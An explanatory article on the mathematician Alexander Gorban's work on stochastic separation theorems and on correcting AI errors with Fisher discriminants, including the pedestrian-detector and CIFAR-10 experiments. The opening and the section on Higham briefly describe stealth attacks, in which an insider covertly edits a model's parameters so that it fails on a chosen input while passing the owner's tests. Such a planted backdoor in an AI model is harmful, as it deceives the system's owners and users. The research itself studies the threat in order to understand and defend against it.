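# Alexander Gorban on stochastic separation, AI error correction and stealth attacks

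## Gorban's career and the geometry behind his work

Alexander Nikolaevich Gorban (1952–2025) was a mathematician and, from 2004, a professor at the University of Leicester in England. His later work examined how the owner of an artificial intelligence system can correct an error without disturbing everything else, and how an attacker can plant one. Both rely on the same geometrical fact. When a system describes each input by hundreds or thousands of numbers, one flat boundary will usually separate a single input from millions of others. An owner can use such a boundary to change the system's answer on an input it gets wrong and almost nowhere else. An insider can use the same method to cause a wrong answer on a chosen input, and the owner's tests will very probably give the same results as before. Gorban and his colleagues Bogdan Grechuk and Ivan Tyukin warned in *General stochastic separation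 theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) that whatever makes a system correctable also makes it vulnerable to attack.

### From Siberia to Leicester

Gorban came from Omsk, in western Siberia. In 1967, at fifteen, he entered the physics department of Novosibirsk State University, which he left without a degree. By one account, the university expelled him in autumn 1969 for joining student protests in 1968 against the conviction of the writers Alexander Ginzburg and Yuri Galanskov. DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, a memorial page from a Russian data conference that dedicated its 2026 meeting to him, mentions only that he decided to study elsewhere. He graduated in mathematics from the pedagogical institute in Omsk in 1973. INNS's *Alexander Gorban*, a page from the International Neural Network Society, on whose board he sat in 2024, lists a PhD in differential equations and mathematical physics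 (1980) and a higher doctorate in biophysics (1990).

By then he was working in Krasnoyarsk, at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Much of his research there was in physics and chemistry, on how systems with very many parts settle towards equilibrium and why some take so long. He began working on neural networks as well in the late 1980s. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed curve. Training is the search for weights that give good answers. According to DAMDID, Gorban developed methods between 1987 and 1999 for training networks faster and for extracting explicit knowledge from data. With D. A. Rossiev and a team of physicians, he applied them to medicine, for instance to estimate the risk of complications after a heart attack. His first book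 on training neural networks came out in 1990. Danil Prokhorov (2023), a researcher at Toyota who had read it as a student, called him a pioneer of the field when nominating him for the society's board. Prokhorov had written papers with Gorban, but the Russian neural network community had already given Gorban the title "Pioneer of Russian Neuroinformatics" in 2017.

In 1998 Gorban proved a universal approximation theorem for networks that combine weighted sums with one fixed continuous function of a single variable, in as many layers as needed. If the graph of that function is not a straight line, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function of several variables as closely as desired. For example, a network that can square and add can also multiply, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. It can therefore build every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous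 function on a bounded region. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but gives no method of finding them, and a network trained on a finite set of examples will generally give wrong outputs for some inputs.

Gorban took the chair of applied mathematics at Leicester in 2004 and directed the university's centre for mathematical modelling, later its Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Data Analytics and Modelling. From 2018 to 2022 he also led a laboratory for high-dimensional data analysis at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, funded by a Russian Ministry of Education and Science programme for research under leading scientists. The university's proposal, *Scalable Artificial Intelligence Networks for Data Analysis in Growing Dimensions*, reads like a plan for much of the work on error correction. The promised results were theorems on separating data points under more general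 assumptions, fast and reversible correction of errors in large existing AI systems, open software for the purpose, and at least 44 papers.

By November 2022 the laboratory had 67 staff and 65 publications, according to *Scalable networks of AI systems for analysis of data of increasing dimensionality*, the project record from its funding programme, Megagrant. The publications include several of the main papers on correcting AI systems. The five results that Megagrant highlights are on other subjects, including equipment for electrocardiograms, a way of refuelling drones automatically, and models of how individual cells develop.

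Gorban's last affiliations overlap. A seminar programme still listed him at Leicester in May 2024, when he lectured in Moscow on stochastic separation theorems. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), which he wrote with Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, lists him at Central University in Moscow. DAMDID adds research posts at AIRI, a Russian AI institute, and at Lobachevsky University. He died unexpectedly on 21 September 2025. The University of Leicester's *Obituaries* lists him as Professor of Applied Mathematics.

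### Tyukin and Higham

Gorban studied AI errors with collaborators, two of whom are important throughout this work. Ivan Tyukin's background is in control theory and adaptive systems, the mathematics of machines that adjust themselves while running. After a period at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan, he came to Leicester in 2007, became a professor there in 2018 and moved to London in February 2022, according to King's College London's *Ivan Tyukin*. He also works on computer vision, where the group first tried many of its ideas. In 2021 he won a national fellowship for research on the mathematics of robust and resilient AI.

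Desmond Higham is a numerical analyst who has been at the University of Edinburgh since 2019 and was previously at Strathclyde. Numerical analysis is the study of computational methods and their errors, including whether a small disturbance to a calculation stays small or grows until it ruins the answer. Higham brought this concern with stability to AI. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Des Higham has been awarded an EPSRC New Horizons grant*, his questions included whether every AI system must be open to deception by slightly altered inputs, and how secure systems are against covert changes to their parameters. He pursued the second question with Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, which considers a "disgruntled member of a software development team" who alters the system itself rather than the data. Higham's current European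 project runs from 2026 to 2030. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes its plan to study "editability", treating small hidden changes to a system's parameters both as a threat and as a way to fix errors without retraining.

### How an AI system represents an input

Gorban's interest in correction began with the premise that AI systems make errors and will keep making them. He stated this in the abstract of his 2024 Moscow lecture, *Data dimensionality and Stochastic separation theorems*, and added that rebuilding a whole system to remove one error is expensive and can create new errors. The alternative is to find the situations in which the system errs and treat them separately, which requires a way to distinguish them from all the situations in which it works.

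An image classifier receives a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer of the network computes new numbers by taking weighted sums of these and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results. Near the end, the list has often shrunk to a couple of thousand numbers, from which the final layer computes the answer. Such an internal list is called the input's feature vector. Its individual entries seldom have a meaning anyone can put into words, but after training, pictures of similar things tend to have similar feature vectors.

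A list of two numbers fixes a point on a sheet of paper, a list of three fixes a point in a room, and a list of 2,000 fixes a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but lengths, angles and distances in it follow the same formulas. This is the system's latent space, and every photograph the system has processed is one point in it. In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) let a device that looks for errors use the system's inputs and outputs as well as these internal numbers.

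The simplest way to sort points in such a space is a linear discriminant. It multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, adds the products, and sorts the point by whether the total is above or below a threshold. The points whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two groups. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more.

Everything then depends on the weights. The statistician Ronald Fisher gave a formula for them in the 1930s. If m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups of points, and S is their covariance matrix, a table of how much the data vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together, then the weights are

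w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂).

For example, suppose two groups have averages of (3, 2) and (1, 1) on two uncorrelated features, with variance 4 on the first feature and 1 on the second. The averages differ by 2 and 1, and dividing these differences by the variances gives weights of 0.5 and 1. The second feature gets twice the weight even though its gap is half as large, because the data vary less along it, which makes a gap there better evidence. With these weights, the averages score 3.5 and 1.5, so their midpoint, 2.5, is a natural threshold.

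Fisher's rule requires only two averages, one covariance matrix and a single solution of linear equations, whereas training a neural network means adjusting weights over and over. This makes the rule attractive for correcting AI systems. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), Gorban and four co-authors called it surprising that such a simple rule could separate errors from correctly solved tasks, even when the number of tasks grows exponentially with the dimension.

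### Why high-dimensional data have almost no middle

In high dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate a single point from the rest of a cloud, because the cloud has hardly any middle. In two dimensions, no straight line can separate a dot in the middle of a cloud from all the others, since some of its neighbours will always be on the same side.

Suppose points are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Shrinking a shape to 0.9 of its size multiplies an area by 0.9², a volume by 0.9³, and an n-dimensional volume by 0.9ⁿ, so the share of points within 0.9 of the centre is 0.9ⁿ. That share is 81% for a flat disc, 35% in ten dimensions, and about 0.003% in a hundred. Of a million random points in the hundred-dimensional ball, about 27 lie within 0.9 of the centre, and the rest lie in the thin outer shell.

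Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In n dimensions, we can choose coordinates so that the first direction lies along one axis. The cosine of the angle between the two is then the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n and the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. For n = 100 that is 0.1, which puts the angle within about six degrees of a right angle. For n = 10,000 it is within about half a degree.

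Mathematicians call the two effects together concentration of measure. Lobachevsky University traces the mathematics to Paul Lévy in 1922 and notes that physicists had used it well before him. The velocities of all the molecules in a litre of gas can be listed as one point in a space of enormous dimension. At a given temperature the total energy could in principle take many values, but it hardly fluctuates, so the point stays near a shell. Josiah Willard Gibbs could therefore calculate with a fixed energy or a fixed temperature and get practically the same answers. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles* (2018), by Gorban, Valeri Makarov and Tyukin, returned to this physics to explain the behaviour of data. It was a short step for Gorban, who had spent decades on the statistical mechanics of large systems.

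Most people who work with data first met these facts as a nuisance called the curse of dimensionality, a name the mathematician Richard Bellman gave them in the 1950s. One part of the curse is that distances become nearly equal. The squared distance between two points at distance 1 from the centre is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. If nearly all the cosines are close to zero, nearly all the distances are close to √2, and in a hundred dimensions they typically differ from it by only about 5%. A method that classifies a new case by its nearest neighbours then has little information to use, because the nearest neighbour is barely closer than any other point. The other part is that the number of examples needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each axis is divided into ten intervals and every cell needs one example, two dimensions require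 100 examples and a hundred dimensions require 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No training set fills such a space, so a system has to answer in regions where it has seen no examples.

Gorban and Tyukin preferred to speak of a blessing of dimensionality. If almost every point lies on the outside of the cloud, nearly at a right angle to almost every other point, a flat boundary can separate such a point from the rest. They proved this in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) and presented it as a finer description of the thin layers known from the classical theory.

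How much of this carries over to a real AI system depends on how its data are distributed. The calculations above assume points scattered evenly in every direction, but feature vectors are not. If a cup on a turntable is photographed from a hundred angles, each picture has thousands of coordinates, yet the pictures all lie along a single closed curve because only the angle changes. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, is one, so the blessing of dimensionality does not apply. Lobachevsky University said the effects become important at about 50 dimensions, and made it one of the laboratory's tasks to distinguish problems that are high-dimensional from those that only appear to be.

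## Why one point can be separated from millions

Gorban and Tyukin turned the almost empty middle of a high-dimensional cloud into a guarantee. Suppose M points lie independently and evenly scattered through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Choose a distance r between 0 and 1, and write ρ for √(1 − r²). Theorem 1 of *Stochastic Separation Theorems* concerns one given point of the M. With probability at least

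1 − rⁿ − ½(M − 1)ρⁿ

this point lies farther than r from the centre, and a hyperplane at distance r from the centre has the point on its outer side and all the others on its inner side.

The proof starts with the position of the given point, which lies within distance r of the centre with probability rⁿ and otherwise lies in the outer shell.

A hyperplane at distance r from the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre to the point, cuts a cap off the ball, and the point lies in that cap. By Pythagoras, the flat base of the cap has radius ρ = √(1 − r²). The cap fits inside half a ball of that radius, so its share of the original ball's volume is at most ½ρⁿ. For n = 100 and r = 1/√2, about 0.71, the cap holds less than one part in 2 × 10¹⁵ of the ball.

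Separation can fail if the given point falls too near the centre, which has probability rⁿ, or if any of the other M − 1 points falls in the cap, which has probability at most ½ρⁿ for each point. The probability that at least one of these events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Subtracting this total from 1 gives the theorem's lower bound on the probability of separation.

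The proof also gives the boundary. Its weights are the coordinates of the given point, measured from the centre, so they require no search. Fisher's formula gives the same weights, up to a common factor, when the data have mean zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction.

### One point, or all of them at once

For every point to be separable from all the rest, each must lie in the shell and have an empty cap of its own. The chance of failure is then at most Mrⁿ + ½M(M − 1)ρⁿ. With r = 1/√2, both rⁿ and ρⁿ equal 2^(−n/2), and the sum is at most 1.5M² × 2^(−n/2). This is below 1% if M² < ⅔ × 0.01 × 2^(n/2). The table compares the number of points this condition allows with the number allowed when only one given point must be separable.

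| Dimensions | One given point | Every point at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 50 | about 670,000 | about 470 |
| 100 | about 22 trillion | about 2.7 million |

The gap has the same cause as the birthday puzzle. In a room of 23 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is about 6%, but the chance that some two people share one is just over 50%, because there are many more pairs. Similarly, with M points, the number of possible failures grows like M when one point must be separated from the rest and like M² when every point must be. The number of points allowed in the second case is therefore roughly the square root of the number allowed in the first. Repairing a single known error requires only the one-point guarantee.

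With 7 × 10¹⁶ points in 100 dimensions, at most about 31 of the others should fall in the cap on average, so one hyperplane fails. A second hyperplane, at right angles to the first, can cut off the remaining points if there are fewer than about a hundred of them and they are in no special alignment. Gorban and Tyukin calculated that the probability of the first cut leaving too many points is below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

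### How much the shape of the data matters

Theorem 1 gives a looser bound than necessary because it keeps the hyperplane at a fixed distance r. The hyperplane can instead pass through the given point x. Another point y then lies on or beyond it exactly when x is inside the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. (This is the school theorem about the angle in a semicircle, extended to n dimensions.) Such a ball has radius at most ½, so it fills at most 2⁻ⁿ of the volume, and half of that on average. In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin used this to find exactly how many points can be scattered uniformly at random while keeping the expected number of failures below 0.01. In 100 dimensions the answer is 1.6 × 10¹⁴, compared with 2.7 million in the 2017 result.

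They did the same for other distributions, with optimal or weaker bounds depending on the case. These are the numbers of points that they could guarantee to be separable all at once, with 99% confidence:

| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Even, in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Even, in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 billion |
| Normal | 2,075 | 14 million |
| Exponential, alike in all directions | 249 | 203,805 |
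| Any log-concave one, alike in all directions | 3 | 109 |

A log-concave distribution has a density whose logarithm is concave, which rules out separate clumps and tails heavier than exponential. Without the symmetry, the number of points guaranteed to be separable for this class grows only like e^(b√n) for some constant b, and a counterexample in the same paper shows that it cannot grow much faster. If each coordinate has an exponential tail, one coordinate can occasionally be huge. When x has a large first coordinate and y has an even larger one, that coordinate alone can put y beyond x's hyperplane, even if the other coordinates are ordinary. If the tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution, the number again grows exponentially in n.

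All these figures are for a hyperplane that passes through the point itself, which leaves no margin. Moving the hyperplane in to 80% of the point's distance from the centre lowers the figure for the 100-dimensional ball from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.2 billion, and moving it in to 60% lowers the figure to about 19,500.

### When the points are not independent

Real data are not independent draws from one distribution. Gorban and his co-authors credited Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, with reminding them of this, and in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* they weakened the assumption that data are drawn this way. Their one-point guarantee requires only the point being separated to be random. The others can be any finite set in the ball, however clustered, as long as their positions do not affect where the random point falls. The random point does not have to be uniformly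 distributed either. In 100 dimensions, its density can be up to 3 × 10¹² times the uniform density in places, and Fisher's rule still separates it from 828,180 other points with 99% probability, even when the hyperplane is 80% of the way from the ball's centre to the point.

Some condition is still necessary. Let y be a random corner of a cube, and let each coordinate of x equal that of y with probability one half and the cube's central value otherwise. The hyperplane that Fisher's rule draws through x always passes through y too, so the rule never separates x from y, in any number of dimensions. A damaged copy of a record, with its missing entries replaced by averages, would behave in much the same way.

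The 2018 paper's most general condition is smeared absolute continuity, or SmAC. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a region of zero volume has zero probability. SmAC also requires convex regions of very small volume to have very small probability in high dimensions. It uses constants A > 0, B between 0 and 1, and C > 0, which are the same for every dimension n and every sample size. If a convex region has at most Aⁿ of the unit ball's volume, each point must fall inside the ball and outside that region with probability at least 1 − CBⁿ, wherever the other points lie.

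A hyperplane can separate a point from the others exactly when the point lies outside their convex hull, the smallest convex body containing them all. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 that even a hull whose number of corners grows exponentially with the dimension fills only a minute part of a high-dimensional ball, if the growth rate is low enough. Under SmAC, a point seldom lands in so small a body, so a hyperplane can usually separate it from the rest.

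This answered a question that David Donoho and Jared Tanner posed in 2009. They had proved a similar result for normally distributed points, seen it in experiments with other data, and asked which distributions share it. SmAC describes a wide class of them, but it is only a sufficient condition, so other distributions may qualify too. Its guarantee is also weaker than the results for the ball. A separating hyperplane exists, but Fisher's formula may not find it, and an iterative search may take a lot of computation. The permitted number of points grows by at most 5% per added dimension, and the theorem's constants give no guarantee for evenly scattered points in 100 dimensions at 99% confidence.

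The separability result for the ball also predates Gorban's work. Another 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi implies that about 10¹⁴ points scattered evenly in a 100-dimensional ball will, with 99% probability, all be corners of their convex hull. Gorban and his colleagues then showed that Fisher's one-step rule can separate them. They called this "surprise number four", after three that Donoho and Tanner had listed.

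Points are harder to separate when the data are clustered. The 2018 paper considers points placed arbitrarily in a ball, each then shifted at random by up to a distance ε. For 100,000 points, separation is nearly certain in 1,000 dimensions when ε = ½, but when ε = 0.1, it takes 20,000 dimensions to reach a 96% probability. Gorban and his co-authors therefore advised finding the clusters first and separating points within each one.

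### Measuring the dimension that counts

The n in these theorems is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and separability itself offers a way to estimate it. Rescale the data so that they vary equally in all directions, and put every point at distance 1 from the centre. Then count how often Fisher's rule fails to separate one point from another with the hyperplane at a fraction α of the distance. For points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, the failure rate is approximately

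(1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n − 2))).

The n that reproduces the observed rate is the effective dimension of the data.

Gorban and his co-authors tested this on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. A face-recognition network, FaceNet, had turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 by discarding directions with little variation. At α = 0.8 the average failure rate was about 0.000076. The formula gives 0.000063 for n = 16 and 0.00011 for n = 15, so the photographs were about as separable as the formula predicts for 16 dimensions. At α = 0.9 the equivalent dimension was 14. When they counted only failures between photographs of different people, it rose to 27 at α = 0.8 and 19 at α = 0.9.

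These numbers are far below the 50 or 100 dimensions at which the guarantees become impressive. In 16 dimensions, even the optimal bound for the ball covers only 36 points at once. Most of the photographs were still separable. Before the points were moved to distance 1, Fisher's rule at α = 0.8 failed to separate 31% of the photographs from at least one other, but only 0.4% from a photograph of somebody else. At α = 0.99, only ten photographs failed in the full comparison. Some of the remaining failures exposed two pairs of identical images that carried different people's names. A theorem about perfect separation of every point is of little use for such a dataset, so it is better for an engineer to measure the failure rate than to rely on the number of dimensions.

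The sharper bounds also matter here, because if the exponent in the bound is wrong by a factor of two, so is the estimated dimension. In 2021 Gorban, Tyukin and three colleagues released scikit-dimension, a free Python package that provides a common interface to most of the known estimators of intrinsic dimension, including one based on separability. They compared the methods on more than 500 datasets. Comparing estimators is useful because even one method can give answers between 14 and 27 for the same data, as it did for the faces.

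### The blessing of dimensionality

Paul Kainen described a "blessing of dimensionality" in 1997 and gave examples in which extra dimensions made a computation easier. In *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Gorban and Tyukin traced the idea back to Gibbs's statistical mechanics, where a system of very many weakly interacting parts obeys simple laws. They connected their work to David Hilbert's sixth problem, his 1900 call to put physics on a rigorous mathematical footing, and wanted to extend that effort to machine learning.

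James Clerk Maxwell's law for the velocities of gas molecules follows from projecting a high-dimensional sphere onto a line, where evenly spread points form a narrow bell curve. The separation proof uses the same projection, onto the line through the given point. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane at 0.71 lies about seven standard deviations out, where there are almost no points. But the physical argument assumes that the parts interact only weakly, and the features a neural network learns can be strongly dependent, which is why the work on SmAC and intrinsic dimension was needed.

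The same geometry can also cause problems for learning methods that save time by choosing many of a network's internal weights at random and fitting only the final layer. These methods in effect build each answer out of random directions. Gorban, Tyukin, Prokhorov and Konstantin Sofeikov examined this in *Approximation with Random Bases: Pro et Contra* (2016). By a bound that Gorban and Tyukin restate, about seven billion random directions in 10,000 dimensions will, with 99% probability, all be within six degrees of a right angle to one another. But random directions are also nearly at right angles to whatever the network has to represent, so each contributes very little. The designer must either use exponentially many of them or allow very large coefficients. The second option can work with fewer directions than dimensions, but a small error in the data may then produce a large error in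 the result.

Changing how distance is measured usually does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. Ordinary distance squares the coordinate differences, adds them and takes the square root. Some researchers had hoped that fractional norms would help, because replacing the square with a power p below 1 makes near and far neighbours look more distinct. But for independent coordinates with well-behaved tails, the sum over n coordinates grows like n and its random variation like √n, so the relative variation shrinks like 1/√n for any p. In 2020, Evgeny Mirkes, Jeza Allohibi and Gorban compared nearest-neighbour classifiers using p = 0.5, 1 and 2 and found no statistically significant difference in performance. In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (May 2025), Tyukin, Gorban and two colleagues proved that for broad classes of distributions, distances concentrate exponentially fast for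 all p between 0 and 1. They also identified exceptional distributions for which the choice of p still matters.

### Selective neurons

Neuroscientists have recorded single cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that respond to one person and hardly to anything else. One cell fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and cells of this kind can also respond to a person's printed name or to the thought of that person. They also learn new associations quickly. One cell responded to a patient's relative but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient saw a single composite picture of the two, the cell responded to the tower as well.

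Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, proposed that high dimension makes it easy for a few of the brain's billions of neurons to do so much. In a simple model, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, which makes it a linear discriminant. By the separation theorems, a neuron that receives many sufficiently independent inputs can pick out one pattern among a very large number. The hard part would be compressing raw sensation into suitable signals beforehand. Strongly connected networks would do this, since Gorban and colleagues did not think isolated simple cells could.

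The recordings fit this only loosely. Several cells respond to each person, and one cell may respond to several related people. The Aniston cell, for example, also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. The brain spreads other information, such as motion, over large populations of neurons. The journal that published the proposal invited comments, and a recurring objection was that real data are nothing like the random distributions in the theorems. Véra Kůrková, a mathematician who had studied nearly perpendicular vectors since the 1990s, stressed the need to move beyond independent, identically distributed data. Vladik Kreinovich was more welcoming and described the whole group of phenomena with Boris Pasternak's phrase "unheard-of simplicity". In their reply, *Symphony of High-Dimensional Brain* (2019), Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin accepted that the difference between theoretical distributions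 and "extremely non-random" real ones has to be taken into account. The theorems make it plausible that a single neuron could be so selective, but only measurement can show whether the inputs of real neurons vary in enough independent directions.

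## Correcting an AI system without retraining it

Gorban's main practical use for the separation theorems was the corrector, a small external device for a legacy AI system (a finished system that people already rely on). The corrector detects inputs on which the system is likely to err and replaces its decision there. Besides separability, the case for building a corrector assumes that AI systems will always make some errors and that retraining is a poor way to remove a single one.

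### Errors and the cost of retraining

In 2021 Gorban and colleagues traced AI errors to uncertainty in the training data, the training process and the world. A training set covers only some of the situations a system will meet, training can produce many different sets of weights, and the world may change after training. Gorban, Burton and colleagues had already seen such errors in a pedestrian detector they trained for *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016). The detector classified all 489,000 of its training images correctly, but raised 189 false alarms in a 435-frame video of Nottingham streets.

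The 2021 paper also warned of a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those that ended earlier waves of enthusiasm, if nobody solved the problem of errors. No such winter has come, and people have adopted AI on a huge scale despite its errors. The premise that errors persist has held up better. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how AI and blockchain systems can work together, language models make some errors even where they perform very well. The survey describes three ways to cope when a model has to settle something like a bet: using the model only where little money is at stake, giving people time to challenge its answers, or letting it decline to answer when it is unsure. Declining to answer is also what correctors have done best in tests.

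Gorban and colleagues argued that retraining a system while keeping its existing skills requires the full training data and a lot of computation, and that nobody knows in advance how likely the process is to damage those skills. The argument is strongest for a single urgent error, since an owner who can wait until a thousand errors have accumulated needs to retrain only once. The group did not expect correctors to make retraining unnecessary. Each correction uses up some of the room that high dimension provides, so new correctors may become less likely to work as old ones accumulate. They compared this to technical debt, the software engineer's term for quick fixes that someone has to clean up later. They proposed eventually retraining the system, using its corrected version to supply the right answers.

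### Building a corrector

The pedestrian detector is a convenient example. It slides a window across each frame of a video and decides whether the window contains a pedestrian. To correct its false alarms, an engineer would do the following:

1. Run the detector and mark its false alarms. For each detection, record the feature vector, in this case 4,096 numbers from a layer near the end of the network.
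2. Subtract the average feature vector from all of them, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
3. Keep only the directions along which the data vary most, which a standard method called principal component analysis finds. Without this, the next step would divide by numbers close to zero and magnify noise. The group tried keeping 50 directions and 2,000.
4. Divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the data vary equally in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
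5. Compute Fisher's discriminant. For a single error in whitened data, the weights are simply the error's own coordinates.
6. Set the threshold at the error's own score, or lower to catch other inputs like it.
7. Cancel any new detection whose score reaches the threshold.

Suppose only two directions remain, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, and the error lies at (4, 2). Whitening moves it to (1, 4). A whitened point (a, b) then scores a + 4b, so the error scores 17. A correct detection at (4, 0.5) becomes (1, 1), scores 5 and passes through unchanged.

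The owner can add more correctors to the corrected system in the same way, and can remove them all to get the original system back. But a corrector learns only from mistakes that a person, another AI system or a bad outcome has already revealed. Somebody also has to choose the replacement decision. This is easy for a false alarm, because the only alternative to "pedestrian" is "no pedestrian". If a system that recognises ten kinds of object gives a wrong answer, nine others remain, and the separation theorems do not help to choose among them.

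### The pedestrian experiments

The simplest corrector that Gorban and colleagues tried skipped the whitening and treated the data as an evenly filled ball. In 25 trials, each with one randomly chosen false alarm, it always removed the false alarm, but on average it also discarded 2.1% of the 114,000 real pedestrians in the training set, or about 2,400 for each error fixed. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the shape of the data, removed 25 false alarms, one at a time, without discarding any pedestrians. One discriminant could also remove all 25 at once without loss, as long as they kept more than 87 directions. It failed with only 50, because a boundary that has to include 25 errors runs closer to the middle of the data cloud, and more dimensions are needed to compensate.

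The videos were harder to correct. In the Nottingham video, the detector made 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. A Fisher corrector removed a single false alarm without losing any pedestrians, but it lost more and more of them as the group built it on more errors. For comparison, the group tried a support vector machine, which searches step by step for the boundary with the widest margin. It removed 13 false alarms from the Nottingham video without losing any pedestrians.

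The support vector machine removed every false alarm in two public videos. In the first, from the French research institute INRIA, it removed 31 false alarms and lost one of 490 correct detections. In the second, from ETH Zurich, it removed nine and lost 118 of 4,288. In the ETH Zurich video, it therefore missed about 13 pedestrians for every false alarm it removed, which would be a bad trade-off in a car's braking system.

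The group built a separate corrector for each video from that video's own false alarms. The perfect scores on false alarms therefore show that a flat boundary can separate known errors, but they don't measure how many errors a corrector would catch in a new video. Those scores also came from an iterative search, not Fisher's one-step rule.

### Catching the next error

A corrector is useful only if it catches similar errors later and leaves correct cases alone. In the two-direction example above, two near-repeats of the error, at (6, 2) and (2, 2), score 17.5 and 16.5, so a threshold at the error's own score of 17 catches one and misses the other. If small variations of an error scatter evenly around it, a boundary through the error will catch only half of them. Lowering the threshold to 13.6, or 80% of the error's score, catches both near-repeats but moves the boundary closer to the correct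 cases.

On the Nottingham video, Fisher's rule removed considerably more false alarms than the group had used to build it, which was somewhat encouraging. But neighbouring video frames look much alike, so some of the extra false alarms were probably repeats of the same error.

In 2021 Gorban and colleagues addressed the problem by replacing points with clusters. They assumed that an error and its variations fill a small ball, and that the other data fill other small balls. They then proved that in high dimension a hyperplane can usually separate one such ball from very many others. Allowing for variations greatly weakens the guarantee, however. In 100 dimensions, with a threshold of 90%, their formulas guarantee with 99% probability that one point can be separated from about 9 × 10¹⁸ others, but that one ball of radius 0.1 can be separated from only about 93,000 others. In 50 dimensions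 the number of balls falls to 30. These limits are on the number of clusters, and each cluster can contain any number of points. The theorem also requires the position of the error cluster to be sufficiently random, and it doesn't help if the errors lie in the middle of a cluster of correct cases.

The group used this idea to build a multi-corrector, which sorts situations into clusters and gives each cluster its own corrector. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their network had learned nine of the classes and classified 73% of new photographs correctly. The multi-corrector had to predict which of the network's answers were wrong. It caught about 70% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 30% of the correct answers.

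This was a proper test on new images, and the result is too weak for automatic correction. Out of 9,000 test photographs, the network would get about 2,430 wrong. The multi-corrector would flag about 1,700 of these, along with nearly 2,000 correct answers. If the system declined to answer on flagged photographs, it would be right on about 86% of the rest, up from 73%, but would leave two in five photographs unanswered.

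The same method added the tenth class, trucks, in 1.32 seconds on a laptop that had taken about ten hours to train the original network, but it used 5,000 photographs of trucks. With 300 clusters and 300 directions, performance collapsed because each discriminant had only about 170 images from which to estimate the variation in 300 directions.

### Learning from a few examples

An owner who wants to act on the first report of an error has only one example to learn from. Machine learning researchers call this one-shot learning, or few-shot learning when there are a few examples. Gorban and colleagues described three situations in which such learning can succeed.

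Sometimes a few features carry all the necessary information. One example is an "optical tongue" for detecting chemicals that irritate skin, which produced 522,242 numbers for each of only 62 chemicals. Researchers replaced each chemical's pattern with its correlations with the patterns in the training set, then kept the main directions of variation, which left five numbers per chemical. Simple classifiers then correctly identified irritants and other chemicals, with more than 90% of each group recognised. If the data vary in many independent directions, without dense lumps, the separation theorems apply and Fisher's rule can work from one example. If earlier training has already gathered similar inputs into tight clusters, one new example can be enough to show which cluster matters.

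When a flat boundary is not enough, kernel methods can provide a curved one. In effect, they compute new coordinates from the old ones, such as squares and products, and draw a flat boundary in the larger space. The group also had a version of the separation theorem for this case. But whatever the shape of the boundary, one example is not enough to determine how far its kind of error extends. That information has to come from the system's earlier training, which must have placed similar inputs close together.

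### A guarantee without high dimension

By 2024 the group had found a guarantee that does not depend on high dimension. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes a corrector that only accepts or rejects a system's answers. It reduces each feature vector to a single score, for instance with Fisher's discriminant. For each answer the system can give, the owner collects M cases in which that answer was wrong and sets a threshold that rejects a fraction Δ of them.

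The fraction of a random sample that falls below any threshold is usually close to the true fraction. A standard inequality puts the probability of a gap larger than ε, at any threshold, at no more than 2e^(−2Mε²), whatever the distribution. The corrector will therefore reject a new error of this kind with probability at least

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ. With 288 recorded errors, Δ = 0.917 and ε = 0.09, this comes to 81%. A corrector that rejected everything would also meet this guarantee, so the theorem includes a second bound, on the probability of accepting a correct answer. That bound depends on how far the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and it promises little if they overlap heavily.

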